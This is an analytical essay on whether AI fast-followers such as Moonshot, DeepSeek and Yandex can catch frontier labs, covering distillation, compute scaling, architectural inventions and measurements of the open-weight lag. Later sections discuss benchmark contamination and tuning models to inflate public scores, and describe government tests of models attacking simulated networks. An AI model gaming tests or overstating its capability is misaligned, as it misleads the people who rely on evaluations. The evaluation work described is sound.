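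Aghion and Bircan report better evidence from a comparison of countries that were equally close to the frontier but organised differently. It covers more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2000. Near the frontier, growth fell more steeply in countries that were less open to trade, and barriers to new firms did more harm. Running out of things to copy would not explain that difference, although countries with open trade and easy entry for new firms may have had other advantages.

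South Korea comes closer to an experiment. The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 bankrupted some of the chaebol, the conglomerates that had dominated the economy, and weakened the rest. Aghion and Howitt (2023) report in *The Creative Destruction Approach to Growth Economics* that new competition then raised productivity growth and patenting, and that more non-chaebol firms entered every industry. Some of this may have been an ordinary recovery from a deep recession, but the case suggests that a country can leave the trap once the companies blocking its exit lose power.

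Economists disagree about whether the data show a "middle-income trap", in which middle-income countries are especially likely to stop catching up. Aghion and Bircan point to Argentina, which had about 40% of American income per person from 1890 until the 1930s and then fell back. Yet Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, describe the world income distribution since the 1950s as largely stable, although growth rates vary widely from decade to decade. If poor and rich countries also mostly keep their relative positions, middle-income countries may not be unusual. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that competition and the entry of new firms matter more as a country nears the frontier.

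### Research culture in AI companies

In November 2024 the pseudonymous writer Gwern made a similar argument about Chinese AI, drawing on the physicist Steve Hsu's account of a visit to China. Larks (2024) reposted the argument in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Gwern thought that Chinese science rewards incremental, easily cited work and discourages risky new ideas, but that Chinese scientists do excellent follow-up research once they have a clear target. Gwern also took Hsu to mean that China wasn't racing to build advanced AI, and that its leaders had a "quiet confidence" that they could copy whatever mattered a few years later and sell it more cheaply.

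A commenter called 1a3orn objected that this was a "lossy reflection" of Hsu and quoted the podcast. In it, Hsu had reported quiet confidence that the United States couldn't stop China's rise, and had described national plans to build data centres and make chips so that China would not fall far behind. Hsu then wrote to clarify that careerist "mafia" groups exist in Western science as well, and that China does pursue big breakthroughs when they are obvious, including in AI. He added that government and industry were coordinating to stay at the frontier.

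Gwern's claim about ambition therefore misreads Hsu. It also looks weaker now that Chinese companies make up five of the nine followers listed earlier. The claim about incentives partly holds, because Hsu agreed that Chinese institutions promote people by counting publications and citations. Hsu's qualification about "obvious" breakthroughs is also compatible with Gwern's point, since a breakthrough is most obvious after somebody else has made it.

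Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, called the leading Chinese developers "perfect fast-followers" after visiting most of them. Many of their core contributors are still students, who absorb new methods quickly and aren't attached to older ones. Lambert found researchers there more willing than American researchers to do unglamorous work and to drop their own ideas if they didn't help the final model. Some academic leaders told him they wanted a more ambitious research culture, but some technical leaders doubted it could come soon, because China would first have to redesign its education system and incentives.

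Much of this supports the view that copying and inventing need different organisations, but part of Lambert's account counts against it. He thinks that building the best models today depends mostly on meticulous work across data, architecture and training, where many small gains have to fit together. If so, the habits of a good follower are also useful at the frontier, and the individualism that people associate with invention can hinder this work. Lambert reports rumours that Meta's Llama organisation collapsed under internal politics, as researchers fought for their own ideas. He had also heard that developers sometimes have to pay off a leading researcher to stop them complaining that their idea was left out of the final model.

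Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti's *Vertical Integration and Distance to Frontier* predicts that firms far from the frontier do best by keeping production in-house, while firms near it gain by outsourcing some of it, which leaves managers more time to innovate. Lambert noticed another difference that fits this prediction. American developers reportedly pay outside suppliers over $10 million for a single training environment, a set of simulated tasks on which a model practises. Chinese developers build most of theirs themselves, which takes up a good deal of their researchers' time. But the researchers gave Interconnects a simpler explanation, that local suppliers aren't good enough. If those suppliers improved, the difference could disappear without any change in how the companies approach research.

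Lambert's evidence also comes mostly from conversations with hosts who knew he would write about them. An employee of one of the developers replied that rivalry between Chinese labs is real and that people may have hidden it from a visitor. The same person doubted that a strong engineering culture would be enough to build superintelligence, saying that power and a purely engineering mindset often overwhelm broader scientific and moral thinking. This opinion is closer to Gwern's conclusion than to Hsu's.

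### The Shanghai warning about distillation

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, made the most direct case that followers in AI stall unless they change how they work. Their project, *O1 Replication Journey*, set out to copy OpenAI's first reasoning model. They first tried to recreate the model's long reasoning by having a program search through many possible solutions, including wrong turns, and training on the results. In the second part of the project, they took a shortcut by prompting OpenAI's o1-mini for long worked solutions to mathematics problems and training an open-weight Alibaba model on tens of thousands of them.

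The shortcut worked well enough that the new model solved 13 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, one more than OpenAI's o1-preview. That small lead could be luck, and o1-mini, which had supplied the answers, solved 21. As *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out, the new model had therefore not outperformed the model it learned from.

Huang and colleagues were worried by how easy this had been. They argued that a model trained by distillation can't surpass its teacher, and that the developer never learns how to build what it copied. The developer then has less reason to invest in its own infrastructure, which makes original research harder and further distillation more attractive. They also argued that students learn what works but not why. They warned of an innovation bottleneck that "could stifle future breakthroughs", with only a few rich organisations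 making real advances. They thought researchers should keep doing fundamental work alongside distillation rather than give distillation up.

To make the worry more precise, suppose that in the earlier example cheap distillation raises the imitation line to 0.6 + 0.3a and leaves the innovation line unchanged. The switching point then moves from 0.5 to 0.75, and a company that always imitates ends at 0.86 instead of 0.71. So far distillation has only helped, and a follower at 0.6 is right to keep copying, since that takes it to 0.78 while innovating would take it only to 0.72. Now suppose that years without practice have also made its researchers worse at inventing, so that the innovation line flattens to 0.3 + 0.5a. Imitation then takes the company further than innovation at any distance behind the leader, so it has no reason to switch and is trapped even without lobbyists or bribed politicians.

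It isn't known whether researchers lose the ability to invent in this way. The experiment showed that distillation is cheap and effective for mathematics, but it didn't compare the later work of developers that distil with that of developers that don't. Huang and colleagues also believed that many rival projects were distilling without admitting it, and graded seven projects on how openly they had documented their work. DeepSeek's R1-Lite received 20 points out of 100 and Moonshot's k0-math 16. Those scores measure only openness, though, and a company may be just as secretive about a method it invented as about distillation.

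The team trained another Alibaba model on 10,750 examples derived from the same mathematical solutions and gave it three safety tests. Its score on one fell from 92% to 86.5%, while its scores on the others rose slightly or stayed the same. The team attributed the drop to the lack of explicit safety training in the examples. A follower can copy a leader's reasoning skill without its safeguards, and may weaken its own.

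### How fast a company can change

One objection to this argument is that companies can change faster than countries. Countries take decades to change their schools, laws and banks, and South Korea needed a financial crisis to loosen the hold of its conglomerates. A chief executive can close a division in a day, and owners who are losing money have good reason to insist on it. Researchers can also leave and start new companies, as former OpenAI staff did with Anthropic and Thinking Machines. Meta's example suggests that a company may recover quickly. Whatever happened inside its Llama organisation, its Muse Spark model was within five points of first place on the Artificial Analysis index by September 2026.

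Switching late also does less harm than the word "trap" suggests. In the original example, a company that imitates until period 5 and then switches goes from 0.71 to 0.90 in three periods. It would be stuck permanently only if something prevented the change or if it permanently lost the skill to invent. Even then, followers as a group wouldn't be stuck, because a new company with different people could take its place. The selection that Acemoglu and colleagues thought important can happen between companies as well as inside them.

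A company can reorganise its teams, but some constraints are beyond its control, such as the quality of the universities it recruits from. Frey argues that the Chinese state increasingly steers credit, licences and contracts towards politically reliable conglomerates, while companies without strong connections, such as DeepSeek, tend to be the most innovative and have little legal protection. That could hold back promising newcomers for years. It matters less for the quality of researchers, since a developer needs only a few unusually inventive people and can look for them across a large population or abroad. These constraints don't apply in the same way to Mistral or Amazon, so a national research culture can't explain why followers in general would stall.

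How quickly a follower reorganises also has to be judged against the pace of the frontier. At the pace assumed in the previous section, the length of task that frontier AI can handle grows tenfold in a year, while an economy growing at 2% a year takes about 116 years to grow that much. Task length and national income are different kinds of quantity, so the comparison is rough, but a year is a long time to spend reorganising in AI. A follower can take that year if it keeps copying in the meantime, but if it waits until a leader has blocked the copying, it has to learn to invent while it is already falling behind.

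## The view that followers become innovators

A follower that has been inventing all along would not have to learn to do so in a hurry. DeepSeek introduced a more efficient form of attention in 2024, Moonshot published a new way of connecting a model's layers in March 2026, and other developers now use both. On this view, the better followers' own innovation rate i is already well above zero, and they would keep improving with nobody ahead of them. It is harder to say how fast, because most of them have far less compute than the leaders, and the leaders invent too.

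### Three inventions and what they save

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, each layer of the model compares the current token with the earlier ones, a step called attention. This requires a key for each earlier token, used to measure how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The model stores the keys and values to avoid recomputing them at every step. Each layer has many attention heads, which carry out this step in parallel. In the standard design each head has its own keys and values, so a long document can fill the memory of several chips. Earlier remedies reduced the number of separate keys and values but performed worse than the standard design, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

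DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one compressed list of numbers per token and rebuilds every head's keys and values from it. According to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026), the list has 512 numbers, and a separate key that records the token's position adds 64. If a layer has 128 heads, and each key and each value has 128 numbers, the standard design stores 32,768 numbers per token and MLA stores 576. In a model with 60 such layers, at two bytes per number, a document of 100,000 tokens would take 393 gigabytes with the standard design and 6.9 with MLA. A design whose heads share eight sets of keys and values would store only about 3.6 times as much as MLA, but DeepSeek claims in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that MLA performs about as well as the full standard design.

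GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, saves compute in reinforcement learning. The review *DeepSeek* (2025) lists it with MLA among the company's four key algorithms. When a model attempts a mathematics problem, training has to establish whether the attempt went better than expected. A common method trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO does without that network. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the average result serves as the expectation:

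advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer scores 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from and the compute is wasted.

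Moonshot invented a new way to move information between a model's layers. Normally every layer adds its output to a running total with the same weight, so in a deep model each layer's contribution gets diluted. *Attention Residuals* (2026), by Moonshot's Kimi team, describes a model in which each layer instead takes a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, with weights that depend on the token. Keeping every layer's output would be awkward in a large training run because chips would have to keep sending those outputs to each other. The practical version therefore groups the layers into about eight blocks, and each layer averages over the blocks' totals in the same way.

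This version matched a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much compute, a saving of 20%. The method slows a finished model by less than 2%. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, also reports a training overhead of about 4%, and if the 20% doesn't already include this, the net saving is closer to 17%. Moonshot then tried the method in a 48-billion-parameter model, and it improved results on every task tested.

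A 17% saving wouldn't transform a company's position on its own, but savings from several changes compound. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports a combined efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold over Kimi K2 from these and other changes.

### Who has taken them up

MLA spread quickly among followers. Raschka lists Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-5, Ling 2.5 and Sarvam among the models that adopted it after DeepSeek. The borrowing has continued since then. In 24 of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 layers, Moonshot replaced MLA with a newer DeepSeek method that uses at most 2,048 earlier tokens at a time. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines attention designs from Moonshot and DeepSeek. Kimi K3 also has a component essentially the same as one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

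The best independent evidence on Moonshot's ideas comes from *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a new open-weight model from the Russian company Yandex. Yandex tested two of the ideas and adopted both. Attention residuals, tested on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, raised scores by about 3 points on a broad knowledge test and 4.9 on school mathematics. Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size, raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points compared with a similar method that Alibaba had used.

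Yandex is a small example of a follower becoming more independent. It built its previous model by further training one of Alibaba's, but trained the new one from scratch, after about six months of work. The new model outperforms the old one in knowledge, mathematics and programming with roughly a third as many parameters. Its design still borrows heavily from Moonshot, though, so Yandex continues to rely on other companies' ideas.

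Academic researchers have also begun to modify the method. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) appeared two months after Moonshot's paper and reconsiders what the layers should select from. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) combines the method with a rival DeepSeek design and compares the versions at four model sizes.

Outsiders don't know whether the leaders use any of these inventions, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the designs of their strongest models. All of those models could contain a follower's idea, so it is easy to underestimate what followers contribute.

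Still, most of these inventions make a known kind of model cheaper to train or run rather than creating a new kind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), each started by a leader. Epoch AI similarly credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models, reasoning models and the scaling laws that relate performance to compute. A follower with DeepSeek's record could clearly keep cutting costs without a leader, but there is much less evidence that it would have invented the next new kind of model, as OpenAI did with o1.

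### Diminishing returns to compute

Perhaps followers don't need to invent that much. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a developer on a small fixed budget will eventually almost match one whose budget grows every year. "Meek" models are those trained on such small budgets. The argument rests on the way a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as training compute C rises:

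L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the total below 1.7. Only the first term can shrink, and halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

In the example, both developers start with $1,000. Each year, better chips give everyone 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The table shows what the formula implies.

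| Years | Leader's spending relative to the follower's | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap in loss | Follower's time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 2.26 | 2.08 | 0.18 | 1.0 years |
| 3 | 46 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | 580 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 340,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

The gap peaks after about three years and four months and then shrinks, even though the leader is spending hundreds of thousands of times more by the tenth year. But the time lag grows throughout. After ten years the meek developer is where the leader was nearly five years earlier, and it counts as having caught up only because the leader's loss has fallen so little in those five years.

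The starting budget and the exact growth rates matter less than the assumptions that both developers train models to predict the same kind of text, that better algorithms reach everyone, and that loss tracks whatever people want from a model.

Followers' inventions help with the second of these, because the meek developer relies on a steady supply of public methods. If the leaders became secretive and public algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year while the leaders' own still improved 2.8-fold, the gap in loss would peak at 0.37 instead of 0.20 and would still be 0.25 after ten years. Published work like DeepSeek's and Moonshot's would do much to keep the public rate up. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a later paper from the same MIT group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) accept that secrecy could slow meek developers substantially, but point out that the long-run result holds as long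 as some progress remains shared.

Yandex's experiments cast doubt on loss as a way to compare models. When its researchers ranked training configurations by loss on held-out training documents, the ranking agreed with the benchmark ranking only 42% of the time by their measure. Ranking by loss on selected code agreed 94% of the time. Two models can therefore be close on one loss and noticeably different in use. The configurations were fairly similar, though, so a huge difference in loss may still matter.

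Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence when they looked at real prices and model sizes. The best models costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had been closing in on the best models overall, but for models of a fixed size, the gap looked constant or even growing.

### Gaps that don't close

Measures with an upper limit favour followers, because a leader that scores 99% on a test can gain at most one more point, while followers can keep improving. Fogelson and colleagues proved that a developer whose compute grows exponentially, but more slowly than the leader's, will eventually converge with the leader on any such measure, though it never will on many measures without a limit.

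The length of task a model can complete is their most telling case. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that the model fails each step with a small probability ε, and that the user wants it to finish with probability q. Then

n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

A model that makes errors on 1% of steps can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time, and one that makes errors on 0.5% of steps can complete a task of about 139. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task a model can complete, however low the error rate already is. If error rates shrink in proportion to the part of the loss above the floor, the leader in the table can handle tasks 2.7 times as long as the meek developer's after five years and 7.2 times as long after ten, even though the gap in loss halves over those same years.

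The right measure depends on the use. Someone who asks a chatbot ordinary medical questions will at some point stop noticing differences between models, but a company that wants a model to run a month-long software project may always notice them. Some dangers also have a threshold. Once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, further improvement adds less to the danger. A developer on a fixed budget would also reach that threshold, but years later. Gundlach and colleagues call the intervening years a "governance window", in which a few developers can learn to handle the capability before it becomes common.

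New training methods are a bigger problem for the argument. Reinforcement learning can teach a model things that no human text contains, so the floor of 1.7 no longer marks the limit of what it can learn. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model applies to this kind of training. A method that raises the returns to compute also gives the most help to the developer with the most compute. Fogelson and colleagues found that developers' scores on bounded measures still converge eventually, but this may take a long time and the gap can widen first.

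"Eventually" could be too late to matter. In the table, the gap widens for more than three years, but the reasoning era that began with o1 gave way to agents after little more than a year. If leaders keep finding methods that restart the process that often, a developer on a fixed budget would never reach the point where the gap starts to narrow. Yet Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took about half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. Diminishing returns can't explain that, so the followers must have been raising their budgets, copying, inventing or doing all three.

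### Ten times less compute

Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that companies short of compute probably can't make up for the shortage. Its test was whether a source of efficiency helps these companies more than it helps the leaders, since an idea that benefits both equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

In Epoch AI's view, followers' own inventions don't pass this test. A shortage of compute pushes a company towards risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a leader with a much larger training run risks more by trying them. But testing ideas also takes compute. Yandex trained each of its main experimental configurations on 2 trillion tokens, against 17.5 trillion for the general stage of the final model. If the experimental models were the same size as the final one, nine such experiments would use about as much compute as that stage. Some inventions, including the Transformer design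 behind all of today's language models, also save a larger share of the compute in larger runs. The leaders' higher pay also attracts researchers, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

The history of reasoning models suggests that copying is fast. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. The copiers did less well in Epoch's example from biology, the seven-month reproduction of AlphaFold 2. The academics' program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Although RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute, the academics probably hadn't matched AlphaFold 2's efficiency either.

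Epoch AI had also heard that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. This is word of mouth, but it illustrates why copying does little to close the gap between leaders and followers, since the lab that copied so quickly is itself a leader. The blogger sriramk attributes the clustering of frontier models partly to their developers' roughly similar access to money and computing infrastructure, which many followers lack.

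Copying doesn't spare followers the cost of research either. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI cites an estimate from other industries that a company's market value rises by 2–3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value isn't the same as capability, but an effect that small doesn't suggest borrowed ideas can replace nine-tenths of a budget. Epoch AI thinks training on leaders' outputs could narrow the gap several-fold, more than it expects from either invention or copied methods.

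Statistical evidence supports the same conclusion. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad knowledge test, and attributed 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to compute. The compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the field made compute only 7.5 times as effective. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, an advantage too small to offset a tenfold shortage of compute.

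Below the frontier, methods mattered far more. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. Most of the followers' inventions are of this kind and help reach a known level of capability with less compute. However, the data end before most reasoning models appeared and count only the compute used in the training run, so they can't establish how much a company gains from spending more on experiments.

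Moonshot's 2.5-fold improvement between Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how much invention can help a follower. It is slightly below the 2.8-fold annual rate that Gundlach and colleagues assumed for the whole field. With cheaper chips as well, Moonshot's effective compute would grow 3.5-fold a year on a constant budget. The leader in their example grows 14-fold a year, and to match that, Moonshot would also have to quadruple its spending every year. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different measures and the 14-fold rate uses spending trends that end in 2022. Part of Moonshot's improvement also came from other companies' ideas. Still, for a company like Moonshot, keeping up seems to depend at least as much on money as on invention.

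The compute gap already existed while the followers were keeping up, which is a difficulty for Epoch AI's view. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that the closed models' lead hadn't grown, given how much more their developers spend on training and research. Epoch AI tentatively explains this by saying that the compute gap hadn't grown much. It expects the gap to widen as American companies finish their new data centres, and quotes Zhipu's chief executive as saying that the real distance may already be increasing.

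Interconnects also expects the closed labs to pull ahead, for somewhat different reasons. The labs' customers use agents such as Claude Code for real work all day, which could provide feedback for reinforcement learning that a follower with fewer such users can't get. Interconnects also expects Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026, and expects this to affect their models three to nine months later. A company short of money would probably cut experiments first, which would make it less able to invent.

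### Research done with AI

AI models can now help develop their successors, and the leaders have the best models and the most chips to run them on. Epoch AI calls this a "wildcard" and judged in April 2026 that the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, though it expected that to change within a few years. The leaders could then extend their lead even if the compute gap stayed the same.

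Followers get much of the same help, but later, because a company can buy access to a leader's model only after the leader releases it. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable. OpenAI waited 218 days after finishing GPT-4 to release it. A follower that relies on open-weight models waits roughly another four months. If the length of tasks the best models can handle grows tenfold a year, a model 114 days old can handle tasks about half as long as the newest model can, and a model nearly eight months old can handle tasks less than a quarter as long.

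How much such a delay hurts a follower depends on whether AI speeds up research once or keeps speeding it up. Suppose AI doubles the pace of a leader's algorithmic progress, so that methods improve 2.8-fold every six months instead of every year, and a follower gets the same speedup eight months later. In those eight months the leader gains an extra factor of two, so a tenfold disadvantage becomes twentyfold and then stays there. If each new model speeds up research further and the follower gets each speedup late, the disadvantage keeps growing.

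Followers have a partial advantage in price. On the tests in Artificial Analysis' index, Kimi K3 cost $0.95 per task at its release, against $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. A cheaper model could be the better buy for research made up of many small jobs, and Moonshot can run its own without paying another developer's profit margin. But GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04, so the leaders' models aren't always much more expensive.

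Followers appear to use models in this way. Yandex had a large language model label several hundred thousand documents, then trained smaller models on the labels to select text for its new system. *Kimi K3*, a set of outside research notes, records that K3 wrote two of the six software projects that Moonshot published with it. Moonshot labels those two as demonstrations, so they are weak evidence of how much K3 speeds up the company's real work. A model that proposes ten times as many experiments is also worth less to a company that can run only a few of them.

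## How far behind the followers are

Since 2024, most measurements have put the best open-weight models between two and ten months behind the best closed ones. Analysts disagree about whether the lag is growing, shrinking or nearly constant, though they often use much the same test scores.

### From a test score to a number of days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score to the day its weights became public. For example, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release.

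By 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. Neither of the two models being compared had changed, but 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The leading closed model by then was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368.

Measuring the lag only on release days makes followers look closer than they usually are. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights came out. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot had scheduled that release for 27 July. If no other open-weight model passed Kimi K3 before K3.1 Pro arrived 100 days later, the lag rose to 194 days and then fell overnight to 64. It averaged almost five months over those 100 days, although each model was only two or three months behind when it came out. Counting from when Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service, 11 days before the planned date for the weights, would cut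 its lag only slightly, to 84 days.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured the lag on each day by taking the open-weight model with the highest score on its capability index and finding the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

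This tolerance probably explains a disagreement over Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Raschka puts it 71 days behind at release. Epoch AI rates it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The two models scored 128 and 130, a difference too small for the index to detect reliably.

The average gap over the same months is 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so 8 points looks like more than four months of progress. The two measures differ partly because Epoch AI applies the tolerance to the time lag but not to the gap in points.

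In October 2025 Epoch AI reported a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. The rise to four months is weak evidence that followers are falling further behind. The three-month figure covers almost three years and averages over levels of capability instead of days. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so four months is well inside it.

### One model, several lags

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short cyberattack tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April, matched one released five months earlier.

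AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing about level with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the cyber skill for the next step.

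Every model had the same token limit in these attacks, but at list prices one full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If success depends partly on luck, the extra attempts would narrow the practical gap between the models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines tests of software, science, mathematics and cyber skills, using a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber skills it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI also tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

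yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, got much smaller numbers from Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The table sets the results for both models side by side.

| Test | Source | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | yaroslavvb | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| Short cyber tasks | AISI | 4 months | 5 months |
| Simulated network attacks | AISI | almost 7 months | at least 7 months |
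| Cyber skills combined | CAISI | about 4 months | – |
| All skills combined | CAISI, Digital Watch | about 6 months | about 8 months |

V4 Pro's lag of 2.2 months is the smallest yaroslavvb has recorded for any open-weight model. On the index, it was closer to the frontier at release than GLM-5.2 was, but on the government tests it was further away.

AISI's range of four to seven months is down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns against assuming that the lag will keep shrinking. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, which open-weight models had not yet had to match. Epoch AI's October report, which described GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, put that model six to seven months behind in cyber skills. This could mean that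 the cyber lag stopped shrinking after the April jump, though Epoch AI and AISI used different tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presents the figure as a gap in overall intelligence, though it covers only cyber skills.

### Public and private tests

Developers can see the questions on most well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a study by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. For each benchmark, the team set a series of thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

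The team found a current lag of four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. It suspects contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies of them got into a model's training data. A developer can also keep adjusting a model until its public scores rise. Epoch AI thinks that makers of open-weight models may do this more than closed labs, and that its own four-month estimate may therefore be too low.

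CAISI's coding results fit this suspicion. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

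Faulty hosting could also produce low private scores. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through an outside hosting company instead of the developer's own service, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Faulty hosting can't easily explain the PortBench result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two other tests.

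Contamination is harder to separate from unfamiliarity. The private benchmarks include visual puzzles, research-level mathematics and long software tasks, while the public ones include school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. A follower that had never trained on a test question could still do worse on unusual tasks because its training had covered a narrower range of them. Interconnects reports that fast followers buy training environments and datasets that leading American labs already have, but later and at a steep discount. The delay alone would put followers behind on new kinds of task.

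The figure for private benchmarks may be somewhat too high. OpenAI has had access to material from one of them, FrontierMath, and closed developers may have seen some of the puzzles from two others through their own services. Such exposure would raise closed models' scores and make the lag look longer. The team also used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which data points to accept, and overruled it in several cases to include more. Still, the team expects the lag on real work to be longer than on any benchmark, because developers train on tasks that are easy to mark, and benchmarks consist of such tasks.

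A follower's model may be four months behind the frontier on a job that resembles a public benchmark, and closer to eight months behind on an unusual one. For someone choosing a model, it matters little whether contamination or unfamiliarity causes the difference.

### Kimi K3 and the changing tests

Kimi K3 had some of the best early results of any follower. Axios reported that it beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared the models on the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, published results. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it beat Fable 5, the strongest closed model, on only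 12, even though Moonshot had chosen the benchmarks.

thezvi thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, with six as the best guess, and expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. On a preliminary and unofficial calculation of Epoch AI's index, it was exactly where the trend for Chinese models would have put it. It was therefore a large step, but about the size of step that earlier models had led people to expect.

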